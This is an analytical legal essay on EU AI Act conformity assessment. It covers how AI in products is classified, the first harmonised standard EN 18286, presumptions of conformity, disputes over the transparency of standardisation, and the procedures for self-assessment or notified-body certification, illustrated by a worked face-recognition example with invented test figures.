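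The maker can lawfully sell the car without a third-party assessment, so on a literal reading none is required and Articles 9 to 15 do not apply to the brakes. This reading suits manufacturers, who would otherwise take on all the AI Act's duties for products they have long assessed themselves. *Product makers to see AI Act interplay with EU safety rules* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that an earlier Commission guidance document had suggested the opposite and met strong resistance. The Commission dropped the document and left the question for its guidelines on high-risk classification.

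Jacobs and colleagues reject the literal reading of Article 6 because of Article 43. Even before the amendment, Article 43(3) restricted makers who can avoid a third party by applying product standards. They may do so only if they have also applied standards that cover the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 deals only with high-risk systems, so if the option to use standards took a product out of the high-risk class, this rule would have nothing to regulate. The toy car must therefore be classified as if its maker had applied no standards. The maker would then need a notified body, so the AI system is high-risk. On this reading, the high-risk class is much larger and includes products such as toys and certain boats.

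The argument is persuasive but incomplete. A toy that infers emotions from a child's face could be high-risk under Annex III, whatever Article 6(1) means. If so, the old rule would still have applied to a few products, even on the literal reading.

The amendment closes most of that gap. The new Article 43(3) provides that classifying a product as high-risk "in accordance with Article 6(1)" does not affect the maker's choice of procedure, including any option to rely on harmonised standards. This provision makes little sense unless a product can be high-risk under Article 6(1) and still have that option. Recital 20 likewise states that a product containing high-risk AI does not automatically need a notified body, and that its maker can still rely on standards where the product law allows it.

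Lawmakers thus expressly settled the procedure and strongly implied the classification. They did not change the disputed words in Article 6(1), so a manufacturer could still argue for the literal reading in court, but it would now have to explain why the new Article 43(3) does not rule that reading out.

The European Commission agrees with Jacobs and colleagues in its draft guidelines. In its view, the option to use standards lets manufacturers choose how to demonstrate compliance, but does not let them decide how risky their AI is. It relies on recital 15 of the Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in November 2025, which states that a toy maker's choice of procedure should not affect the classification. That recital concerns only toys, but the Commission applies its reasoning to other products.

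Standards on sharp edges and flammable fabric can make a toy car safer, but they don't show that its AI will brake in time, so it would be odd if applying them exempted the AI from scrutiny.

Like the Blue Guide, the guidelines are not binding, as the general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states. The Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

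The toy maker can now rely on standards only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, in addition to the toy standards. If any requirement lacks a standard or specification when the rules start to apply in August 2028, the maker will apparently need a notified body.

This seems to conflict with another sentence in the same paragraph of Article 43(3), under which makers need not choose a third-party procedure "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system". A toy maker that has met every toy standard could argue that the AI is the only reason it needs such a procedure. The better reading is probably that the specific condition prevails and the general sentence only rules out an automatic duty to use a third party. Otherwise the condition would have no effect in the situation lawmakers wrote it for.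 Until the Commission or a court confirms this, a toy maker without complete AI standards should budget for a notified body.

### The gap for custom-made medical devices

The broader reading of Article 6(1) covers only cases where a maker avoids third-party assessment by applying standards. The Medical Devices Regulation normally requires a notified body for devices in its higher risk classes, but Article 52(8) exempts custom-made devices other than class III implants, whether or not the maker applies any standards. For these exempt devices, the answer to question 3 is therefore "no", and their AI is not high-risk unless Annex III lists the use.

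Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions that could cause a patient's death. The Medical Devices Regulation puts this software in its highest risk class, but under the AI Act its maker is not subject to either the third-party assessment or the underlying requirements, including those on data, human oversight and accuracy. Jacobs and colleagues think the gap is probably unintended and call on lawmakers to close it urgently.

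The gap is serious for any patient it affects, but so far it is probably small. Under the regulation, a custom-made device is one made for a particular patient on a written prescription, which excludes mass-produced devices that are only adapted to a patient. A tumour detector sold to a hundred hospitals is not custom-made just because it gives each patient a different result. More systems could fall into the gap if developers start building or retraining models for individual patients, which is a plausible direction for personalised medicine. The makers would still have to follow the medical device rules for custom-made products, but those rules do not include the AI Act's requirements.

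The 2026 amendment did not close the gap. The Commission cannot easily close it either, because it may add new uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, and medical devices are not one of them. To close it, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act or the Medical Devices Regulation.

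## How Commission implementing decisions give standards legal effect

The makers of the stadium software and the AI toy car can do without a notified body only if they apply harmonised standards. A standard counts for this purpose only after the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal. The Commission adopts one implementing decision to request the standards and another to publish the reference of a finished standard. One standard for the AI Act, on quality management systems, completed this process in October 2026.

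### The two requests

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act on 22 May 2023, in request C(2023)3215, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter in which European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry into the process. The Act was still a proposal then and was not published in the Official Journal until July 2024, so CEN and CENELEC spent more than a year working on standards for a law whose wording could still change.

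According to a timeline shown to the Council of the EU, the Commission adopted a new request, C(2025)3871, in the second quarter of 2025. It is tied to the final Act and repeals the first request. CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline and the extended one.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten topics for the requested standards. Eight concern the AI system: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They correspond to Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15 of the Act, with the last three all falling under Article 15. The other two topics are the provider's quality management system, including monitoring after sale, and conformity assessment. Technical documentation, which Article 11 requires, has no topic of its own, so standards on other topics would have to cover it.

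### Drafting in JTC 21

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Once they agree on a draft, it normally goes through a public consultation called the Enquiry and then a Formal Vote by the national members.

Commission officials take part in JTC 21 but do not write or vote. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said seven of its staff were registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems in the drafts early.

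In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found many problems. Their main objections concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Experts cannot fix such problems with a few edits, so the committee was probably not surprised when the deadline was missed.

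The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two measures meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave their final comments. If a draft did well in the Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a Formal Vote.

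When the vote is skipped under the second measure, JTC 21 deals with the Enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it starts to prepare right after publication. The published standard may therefore still contain a defect that a consumer group found during the Enquiry. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and the Commission can still refuse to publish a reference. Because a reference names a particular edition, providers could build their procedures on the first version and have to revise them soon afterwards.

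### How the Commission assesses a finished standard

Under Article 10(6) of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, the Commission must publish a standard's reference "without delay" if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. For many product laws, the Commission hires outside consultants to assess whether it does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the Commission decided to assess standards for the AI Act itself, with the AI Office in charge and the Commission's Joint Research Centre available to help.

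The officials nevertheless use the consultants' checklist. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests to be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance objectively. A standard that only told the provider of a CV-sorting system to reach "appropriate" accuracy should therefore fail.

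Another item on the checklist suits AI less well. A standard's requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company that makes it or that company's competence or resources. This is sensible for a lift brake, but a quality management standard consists almost entirely of requirements for the company, as does Article 17 of the AI Act, which the standard is supposed to support. The Commission must have applied this item loosely or set it aside when it approved the AI Act's first standard.

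The Commission has also rejected ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard for AI management systems that many companies already use, although adopting it would have saved JTC 21 a good deal of work. The Commission found that the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ fundamentally from those of the AI Act. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A supplier of recruitment software could use solid contracts and insurance to manage the risks to its own objectives very well while its product went on rejecting qualified applicants. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may still show that a company is well organised, but it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

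### Decision 2026/2274 and the first standard

The standard that succeeded is EN 18286:2026, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Its draft entered the Enquiry on 30 October 2025, seven weeks later than planned, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard apparently did not need the shortcut agreed in October 2025.

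According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. The Commission published its reference on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The process took almost three years and five months from the first request, and the Commission's final assessment took at most about three months of that.

EN 18286 sets requirements for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and links it mainly to Article 17. That article requires written procedures for tasks such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting.

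A decision of this kind identifies the edition of the standard, without reproducing its text, and sets out any restriction, meaning a part of the standard for which the Commission withholds legal effect. An annex in the standard itself matches its clauses to the provisions of the Act they cover. A provider that wants to rely on EN 18286 needs to read both the decision and the standard, because a clause without an entry in that annex creates no presumption of conformity, even if it is technically sound.

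The standard's legal effect is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's claim that it "changes everything", and even the basic presumption of conformity is open to doubt. In practice, the standard may well change a lot for a company that has never had written procedures for its AI.

### Does the presumption reach Article 17?

Under Article 40(1) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to referenced standards is presumed to meet the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), as far as the standards cover them. Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, is in Section 3. Read literally, Article 40(1) therefore grants no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

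The rest of the paragraph supports the literal reading. Lawmakers extended the presumption beyond Section 2 to certain obligations for general-purpose AI models in Chapter V. They could have added Article 17 there but did not. The European Commission also wrote in recital 4 of request C(2025)3871 that the presumption concerns Articles 9 to 15.

Yet the Commission also acts as if a presumption for Article 17 were possible. It included the article in its request, and it told the Ombudsman that it had examined ISO/IEC 42001 when checking whether international standards "could suffice for giving presumption of conformity" to parts of the Act, naming Article 17. But the Commission can't create a presumption by publishing a reference when the law provides one for a different section. It may think a harmonised standard would be pointless without a presumption, though providers could still use the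 standard as a common method.

The literal reading is stronger. A provider that follows EN 18286 probably has good evidence of compliance with Article 17 but no statutory presumption. In most disputes the difference would be small, because an authority that rejected a system built on the standard would have to explain why the Commission had found the standard satisfactory. The difference would matter in a close case, where the provider might have to prove that its procedures are adequate. A provider can protect itself with little effort by keeping a table that matches each point of Article 17 to its own procedures and records. If the standard's annex also lists provisions in Section 2, the presumption applies to those as usual.

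### What this means for a biometric provider

As of early December 2026, EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard known to have its reference in the Official Journal. Applying it does not exempt the provider of the stadium software from using a notified body, because Article 43(1) makes internal control depend on standards used to show compliance with Section 2, and EN 18286 was not written to cover that section.

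The standards that would help are the ones that cover the eight system topics. Two of them, *prEN 18229-1* on logging (iTeh Standards, 2026) and *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity (iTeh Standards, 2026), were still drafts in mid-2026. Slovenia's standards body dated its editions of both drafts 1 July 2026. It had dated its edition of the EN 18286 draft 1 January 2026, nine and a half months before the reference to that standard appeared. At the same pace, the references for logging and cybersecurity would appear in April 2027, well before the rules for biometric systems begin to apply that December. This estimate is based on only one standard and is probably optimistic, because standards bodies are used to working on quality management but not on securing neural networks against attack.

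A single late standard could keep a provider from using internal control. If the Commission publishes a standard with a restriction, Article 43(1) requires a notified body only for the restricted part, but the Act has no such concession for a standard that does not exist. A company that wants to sell face recognition in December 2027 should therefore approach a notified body now and not count on internal control being available.

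### What a presumption proves

According to the European Commission's FAQ, a presumption of conformity "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to public authorities, which must show that a system does not comply. Without the presumption, the provider has to convince the authority that its own methods satisfy the law.

The European Commission's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST* limits the presumption of conformity to the legal requirements that a standard covers. If the provider of the CV sorter follows a referenced standard on logging, the authority must start by assuming that the logs are adequate, but it need not assume anything about the tool's accuracy or its treatment of older applicants. The presumption also does not show that the provider followed the standard. Where no notified body is involved, the provider itself asserts this.

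An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence. It might test the CV sorter on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age and find that the older candidate regularly ranks lower. The presumption would apply only if the provider had followed the standard on data. If it had, the fault might lie in the standard, and Article 79 lists shortcomings in harmonised standards among the possible reasons for non-compliance. The case can then go to the Commission, which must review the standard under Article 81 if it finds the national measure justified. Under Article 82, authorities can also demand action on a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

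In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a private lawsuit, a builder had sued the supplier of stone that cracked the floors and ceilings of a new youth centre in Dublin. The Court of Justice held that the presumption attached to the European standard for such stone did not bind a national court deciding whether the goods were fit for sale. The case concerned construction products and Irish sales law, so it does not establish that a rejected job applicant could sue for discrimination even if the recruiter's software met every standard, but its reasoning suggests this.

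Under Article 11 of the standardisation regulation, a member state or the European Parliament may lodge a formal objection if it considers that a standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. If the standard is already referenced, the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Companies and civil society groups can comment during the Enquiry, but they cannot lodge a formal objection themselves and must persuade a government or Parliament to do so.

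### When the Commission may write the rules itself

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and the Commission can adopt them by implementing act without the agreement of CEN or CENELEC. Article 41 of the AI Act permits this only if two conditions hold. First, the Commission must have requested standards, and either no standards body accepted the request, the standards were not delivered on time, they do not comply with the request, or they do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to harmonised standards covering the requirements in question, with none expected within a reasonable period.

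The delays since April 2025 satisfy the first condition for the eight system topics. Whether they satisfy the second is debatable, because CEN and CENELEC still promise results and nobody has defined a reasonable period. Lawmakers also wrote, in the recital reproduced by Springlex, that the Commission should take into account whether a standard is late because it is technically complex before considering a replacement.

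The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage", but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime, it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance could make it clearer to the provider of a CV sorter how to test the system, but it would not allow the provider of the stadium software to use internal control. If the standards are still missing in the summer of 2027, the Commission will have to choose between writing common specifications for biometrics and leaving every biometrics provider dependent on notified bodies.

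To write common specifications quickly, the Commission's experts would have to settle the same technical questions that have occupied JTC 21 for years, with fewer people. Once the Commission publishes the reference of a harmonised standard, it must repeal any common specification that covers the same requirements, so providers might have to adapt first to the specification and then to the standard.

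### Joint standards for AI in products

The surgical robot's maker already follows standards for medical devices, including one on risk management. A separate AI standard on risk management could require a second set of documents, perhaps with a different definition of risk. The EU's 2026 amendment addresses this kind of overlap with a new Article 40(2), which requires joint standards that serve both the AI Act and a sectoral product law.

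For manufacturers this is one of the more useful changes in the amendment, provided the standards arrive. The toy maker, for example, needs standards of both kinds to assess its car itself, and a joint standard could cover some of each. Joint standards are difficult to organise because JTC 21 has the AI experts, while other committees write the standards for toys, lifts and medical devices. The Commission's review in February 2025 found problems with how standards fitted together even inside JTC 21. The product rules do at least start later, which gives the committees eight months more than they have for the uses in Annex III.

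### Private drafting, public effects

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and companies that sell AI help to write their standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that the AI committees are heavily skewed towards the technology industry and that corporations are writing the rules for their own products in private, including rules on preventing violations of fundamental rights. Standards for lifts raise the same issue in principle, but engineers can largely agree on when a cable is strong enough. How much a CV sorter's error rates may differ between men and women is a political question.

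In *James Elliott Construction*, the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised European standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over the standardisation process, including its "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies. After the judgment, the Commission tightened its checks and moved the references to the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation.

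The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerned access to standards. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toys. Standards bodies sell these documents and protect them by copyright. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards, because people must be able to know the law that applies to them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, and says a standard becomes part of that law when its reference is published. Anyone should therefore have been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since 14 October 2026, although shops such as iTeh Standards still sell it. A rejected job applicant could learn from it which procedures the software's provider ought to have, but not whether the provider has them.

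Neither judgment settled who may see how a standard was developed. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the minutes of JTC 21's meetings and the names of its experts' employers, and wanted consultants to disclose their clients. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was already a principle of the standards bodies and part of a code of conduct that participants must respect. However, when participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code forbids them to reveal other participants' identities or employers without prior consent.

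In July 2025, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions. In its reply to the inquiry, the Commission defended the arrangement, saying that it did not hold the minutes or know the experts' employers. It argued that the 2024 judgment did not apply to drafts and minutes because they were not part of EU law, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also argued that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needed.

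The last argument is a reasonable objection to excluding people with an interest, because standards for machine learning written without anyone who builds it would probably be poor. Publishing the names of their employers would exclude nobody, so the argument doesn't apply to that proposal.

As evidence that JTC 21 balances different interests, the Commission cited a survey begun in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, which is what the complainant wanted to know, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The committee's organisation is better evidence. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association for smaller companies, leads the working group that wrote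 EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. Money remains a constraint, as the trade unions receive an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all their standardisation work, including AI.

Anjinho was not fully satisfied. She pointed out in the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and lists of participants. This is the more careful reading of the judgment, because the Court was considering only a request for finished standards and its silence about minutes does not amount to a refusal.

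The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho also made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced this request on 27 November. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, which regards the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC as a matter for those bodies.

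A change in the law could do more, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of European standardisation. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the reform would make the system faster and give smaller companies more representation. Those aims can conflict, as the measures of October 2025 showed. A small group of experts finishes a draft sooner because fewer people have to agree, but it is less likely to include someone from a trade union or a ten-person company.

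## Carrying out the assessment, alone or with a notified body

Most of the standards are still missing, so the provider of the CV sorter has to choose its own methods for assessing its system, and the company that sells the stadium software has to convince a notified body that its methods are good enough. Annex VI of the AI Act describes internal control in four short points, while Annex VII, on assessment by a notified body, is several times as long. Both procedures cover the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation.

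### Internal control

Under Annex VI, reproduced in its amended form by Osborne Clarke, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It also verifies that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

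Article 17 lists thirteen subjects that the quality management system must cover, including the division of responsibilities among managers and staff. A ten-person company can have simpler procedures than a large one, but its AI systems must meet the same requirements.

The technical documentation takes more work. Annex IV requires, among other things, the reasons for the main design choices, the origin and labelling of the training data, the measures for human oversight, the accuracy for specific groups of people, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. Article 9 requires it to define metrics and thresholds before testing, so the provider of the CV sorter can't choose thresholds to fit the test results.

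A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), written before the 2026 amendment, suggests that the provider first collect all its documentation and confirm that it covers every requirement. The provider would then choose a suitable method for assessing each requirement, such as a document check or a test of the system, and record what it did.

The third check can reveal differences between the documentation and the actual work. Suppose the file on the CV sorter describes training data from fourteen countries, but the engineers dropped the data from three of them because it was poorly labelled. The documents would then describe a system that the provider did not build, even though each may look fine by itself.

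AESIA considers the assessment passed once the provider has completed these checks. Annex VI does not require a report, nor does it require the person who checks the system to be independent of the people who built it. AESIA advises giving the third check to qualified staff who know the system, who in a small company will often be its developers. A careful provider would also have someone outside the development team sign off.

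Nobody outside the provider has to read the documentation, inspect the data or test the model before the first sale. Authorities can demand the evidence later, and the provider must keep the documentation available to them for ten years after the system reaches the market. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

### Applying to a notified body

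Annex VII largely mirrors Module H1 of Decision 768/2008/EC, according to Jacobs and colleagues. In that module, a notified body approves the manufacturer's quality system and examines the product's design. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) interprets Annex VII as requiring two applications, one for the quality management system and one for the technical documentation.

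The application for the quality management system must contain:

- the provider's name and address
- a list of the AI systems that the quality management system covers
- the technical documentation for each of those systems
- documentation of the quality management system on every subject in Article 17
- a description of how the provider keeps the quality management system adequate and effective
- a written declaration that the provider has not lodged the same application with another notified body

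The other application repeats the name, address and declaration and adds the technical documentation for the system the provider wants to sell. The declaration keeps a provider from applying to several bodies at once and accepting the most lenient answer.

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, but a provider can't truthfully declare conformity until the assessment is complete. A draft is presumably enough until then.

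AESIA advises providers to ask whether the notified body is designated for their type of system and whether it has its own application form. Spain's notified body for medical devices, for example, prescribes how manufacturers sort their documents into folders.

### What the body may demand

The body first decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and must give reasons for its decision. For the technical documentation, Annex VII gives it further powers, with stricter conditions for access to the model:

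- **Data:** where relevant, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, but only as far as its task requires. The provider may give this access remotely.
- **Evidence and tests:** the body may require more evidence or more tests. If the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.
- **The model:** the body may examine the trained model, including its parameters, only if this is necessary to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for its request, and the law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

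The conditions on model access protect the model, which is often a provider's most valuable asset. For many requirements they hinder the assessment little, because testing a face-recognition system on thousands of images reveals more about its accuracy than inspecting its parameters. They are a bigger obstacle when testing security. Article 15 requires suitable protection against inputs designed to make a model fail, and a tester with the parameters can calculate such inputs directly, for instance a pattern on a pair of glasses that hides the wearer from the system. Without the parameters, the tester has to search by trial and error and may miss a weakness that a determined attacker would find. To get access, the body would have to explain why its outside tests were not enough.

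Annex VII does not prescribe how many tests to run or how to sample the data. A draft standard, prEN 18285, could fill part of this gap. According to VDE, a German organisation that itself certifies products, the standard would set phases and checkpoints for the assessment and specify the types of evidence needed for each requirement. Until the standard is ready, two competent bodies could reasonably demand different amounts of evidence for the same system.

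### Refusal and appeal

The notified body must refuse the certificate if the system does not meet the high-risk requirements, and it must give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the body must explain what is wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying for a new assessment.

A notified body may refuse a provider's application at the outset. AESIA reports that notified bodies for products often do this because they can see that the product will not pass. The manufacturer then has to correct the defects before the body will accept the application.

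Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against a notified body's decisions, but does not specify who hears the appeal, how long it may take or what the provider may do in the meantime. A provider should therefore ask about the procedure before signing a contract. A provider that is refused a certificate can also apply again, though AESIA says it must first change the system or the documentation. Taking the same file to another body is unlikely to help, because notified bodies must inform one another of the certificates they refuse.

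### Certificate, declaration and registration

If an assessment under Annex VII is successful, the notified body approves the quality management system and issues a certificate for the technical documentation. Under either procedure, the provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. If it used a notified body, that body's identification number follows the marking. The provider of an Annex III system must also register itself and the system in the EU database before the system goes on the market or into service.

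| Document | Who prepares it | Main content | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Notified body | Provider's name and address, conclusions of the examination, any conditions, and data identifying the system | At most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, with extensions of the same length after reassessment |
| EU declaration of conformity | Provider | Identity of the system and provider, statement of conformity, standards used, and details of any notified body and certificate | Provider keeps it up to date and available for ten years after the system reaches the market |
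| Database entry | Provider or its representative | Intended purpose, data used and operating logic, countries of sale, copies of the declaration and any certificate | Provider keeps it up to date |

The provider takes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration. If the system processes personal data, the provider must also state that it complies with EU data protection law. Serban and colleagues expect this declaration to include a data protection impact assessment where the law requires one. The provider's statement matters for face recognition because Annex VII does not require the notified body to check compliance with data protection law, so a certificate does not establish that a stadium may lawfully scan its visitors' faces.

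Registration requires no one's approval, but it makes some information public. For a system such as the CV sorter, the provider must upload the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. A rejected applicant could therefore look up the provider's stated accuracy figure. The technical documentation, including the test reports behind that figure, stays private.

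Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the database, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers. AI in Annex I products does not need to be registered unless its use also appears in Annex III.

### Changes and later audits

The notified body remains involved after issuing the certificate. The provider must tell it about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The provider must also report planned changes to its quality management system and to the list of AI systems it covers.

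Under internal control, the provider of the CV sorter decides for itself whether a change is a substantial modification, whereas the stadium company would have to ask the notified body.

The body must also carry out periodic audits to check that the provider still follows its approved procedures. It may visit the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, and may retest certified systems. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits. For medical devices, AESIA describes annual audits as well as unannounced visits. Annual audits would be far apart for software that changes every few weeks, so the duty to report changes between audits is more important for AI than for most devices.

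### Lighter documentation for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) may provide the information in Annex IV in a simplified manner. The 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 employees. The EU explained in the recitals that these companies face similar administrative burdens to SMEs and should not suddenly come under the rules for large enterprises as they grow.

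A company that chooses this option must use a form that the Commission has to create, and notified bodies must accept it. As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have published the form, so small providers preparing now must work from the full list in Annex IV. The form will shorten the paperwork but not the testing, because the system must meet the same requirements.

### A face-recognition system from application to certificate

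Suppose the company behind the stadium software has 60 employees and has not yet sold the system. The software alerts stewards when it recognises a banned fan. The company wants to start selling in December 2027, when the rules for biometric systems begin to apply, and submits both applications in January 2027. The test results below are invented.

The company's file reports that the system recognises 95% of banned fans and wrongly matches only 0.1% of other people. In a stadium with 40,000 spectators, 20 of them banned, the system would correctly identify 19 banned fans and raise about 40 false alarms:

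20 × 0.95 = 19 correct alerts

39,980 × 0.001 ≈ 40 false alerts

So about two thirds of the alerts would concern innocent people. The notified body should not accept "99.9% accurate" as a sufficient description of such a system, and the company has to explain in its documentation why its metrics are suitable.

False alarms also make human oversight essential. Under Article 14, the company must design the oversight measures so that stewards act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Under Article 12, the system must be able to log the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the images that led to a match and the people who checked the result. The notified body can test these functions without examining the model's internals.

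The notified body first reviews the quality management system and finds no rule on who may approve a new version of the model. The company adds one, and the body approves the system.

The next problem is that the company's test found too few errors among older women to estimate their error rate reliably. The company tested the software on 1,000 women over 60 and found one false match, a rate of 0.1%, the same as for everyone else. But the 95% confidence interval, a range of error rates reasonably compatible with the result, extends from almost zero to about 0.56%. At the upper end, older women would be falsely matched more than five times as often as other spectators.

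The body therefore requires a larger test. Among 20,000 women over 60, the software produces 90 false matches, or 0.45%. The body examines the training data, finds very few older women in it, and concludes that the data is not sufficiently representative. It refuses the certificate and gives this reason in its decision.

The company collects more data, retrains the model and applies again. The false-match rate for older women falls to 0.12%, and the notified body accepts the result. The Act sets no limit for this rate, so another body might have demanded a lower one.

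The body then tries to fool the system with printed patterns. If these tests were inconclusive and the body had no other reasonable way to settle the question, it could ask for the model's parameters. In this example the tests are clear enough, so the body issues a four-year certificate. The company signs the declaration, adds the CE marking with the body's number and registers the system. It can then begin selling the system.

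### How long it takes and what it costs

The best available figures for duration come from medical devices. AESIA reported in December 2025 that assessments in Spain had taken roughly 6 to 12 months on average from application to approval, but some were now taking as long as 18 months. If the stadium company applied in January 2027, its assessment would end between July 2027 and July 2028 at that pace. It would need to finish in about eleven months to be ready by 2 December 2027, which leaves little room for a refusal and a second application.

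These figures are only a rough guide. A face-recognition company needs no clinical evidence, which could make its assessment faster, but notified bodies have much less experience with AI than with medical devices. Documentation from a regulatory sandbox could save time, because notified bodies must take a provider's participation into account. Article 46 lets an authority authorise a system before its assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons such as a threat to public security, not because the notified body has a long queue.

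Cost estimates are older and less certain. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that complying with the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost suppliers another €3,000 to €7,500. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost a company without one €193,000 to €330,000.

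All these estimates predate the final Act. The estimate for verification looks too low for the stadium software. If an assessor charged €1,500 a day, €7,500 would pay for five days, which is hardly enough to audit the company, review its data and repeat its tests. The cost of the quality management system could matter more to a small company than the notified body's bill, and providers using internal control have to pay for such a system too. Smaller companies are entitled to lower fees from notified bodies, in proportion to their size.

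Some companies may use private testing while they wait for a notified body. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported in October that BSI, the British standards and certification company, had started schemes that cover high-risk biometrics. Such a scheme could reveal weaknesses before the formal assessment, but it cannot replace a certificate under Annex VII.

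### Should providers assess themselves?

In recital 125 of the AI Act, lawmakers justified internal control mainly on the grounds that professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, while most Annex III systems posed different risks. They therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", except for biometrics.

Providers also know their systems best. The developers of a CV sorter know which data they discarded and which tests went badly, while an assessor has to reconstruct this from documents. Requiring certificates for all recruitment, credit-scoring and education systems by December 2027 would send many providers to a small, new group of assessors. Large companies could afford to wait, but a start-up with one product might not survive a year without sales.

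A provider that assesses itself also remains responsible for the result. Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments* quotes the lawyer Wesley Horion on a related self-assessment, in which the provider judges whether its system is high-risk. Horion considers this a deliberate choice to reduce administrative burdens rather than a loophole, and says it "significantly raises the stakes for providers". The same reasoning applies to internal control if authorities check often enough to make a false declaration risky.

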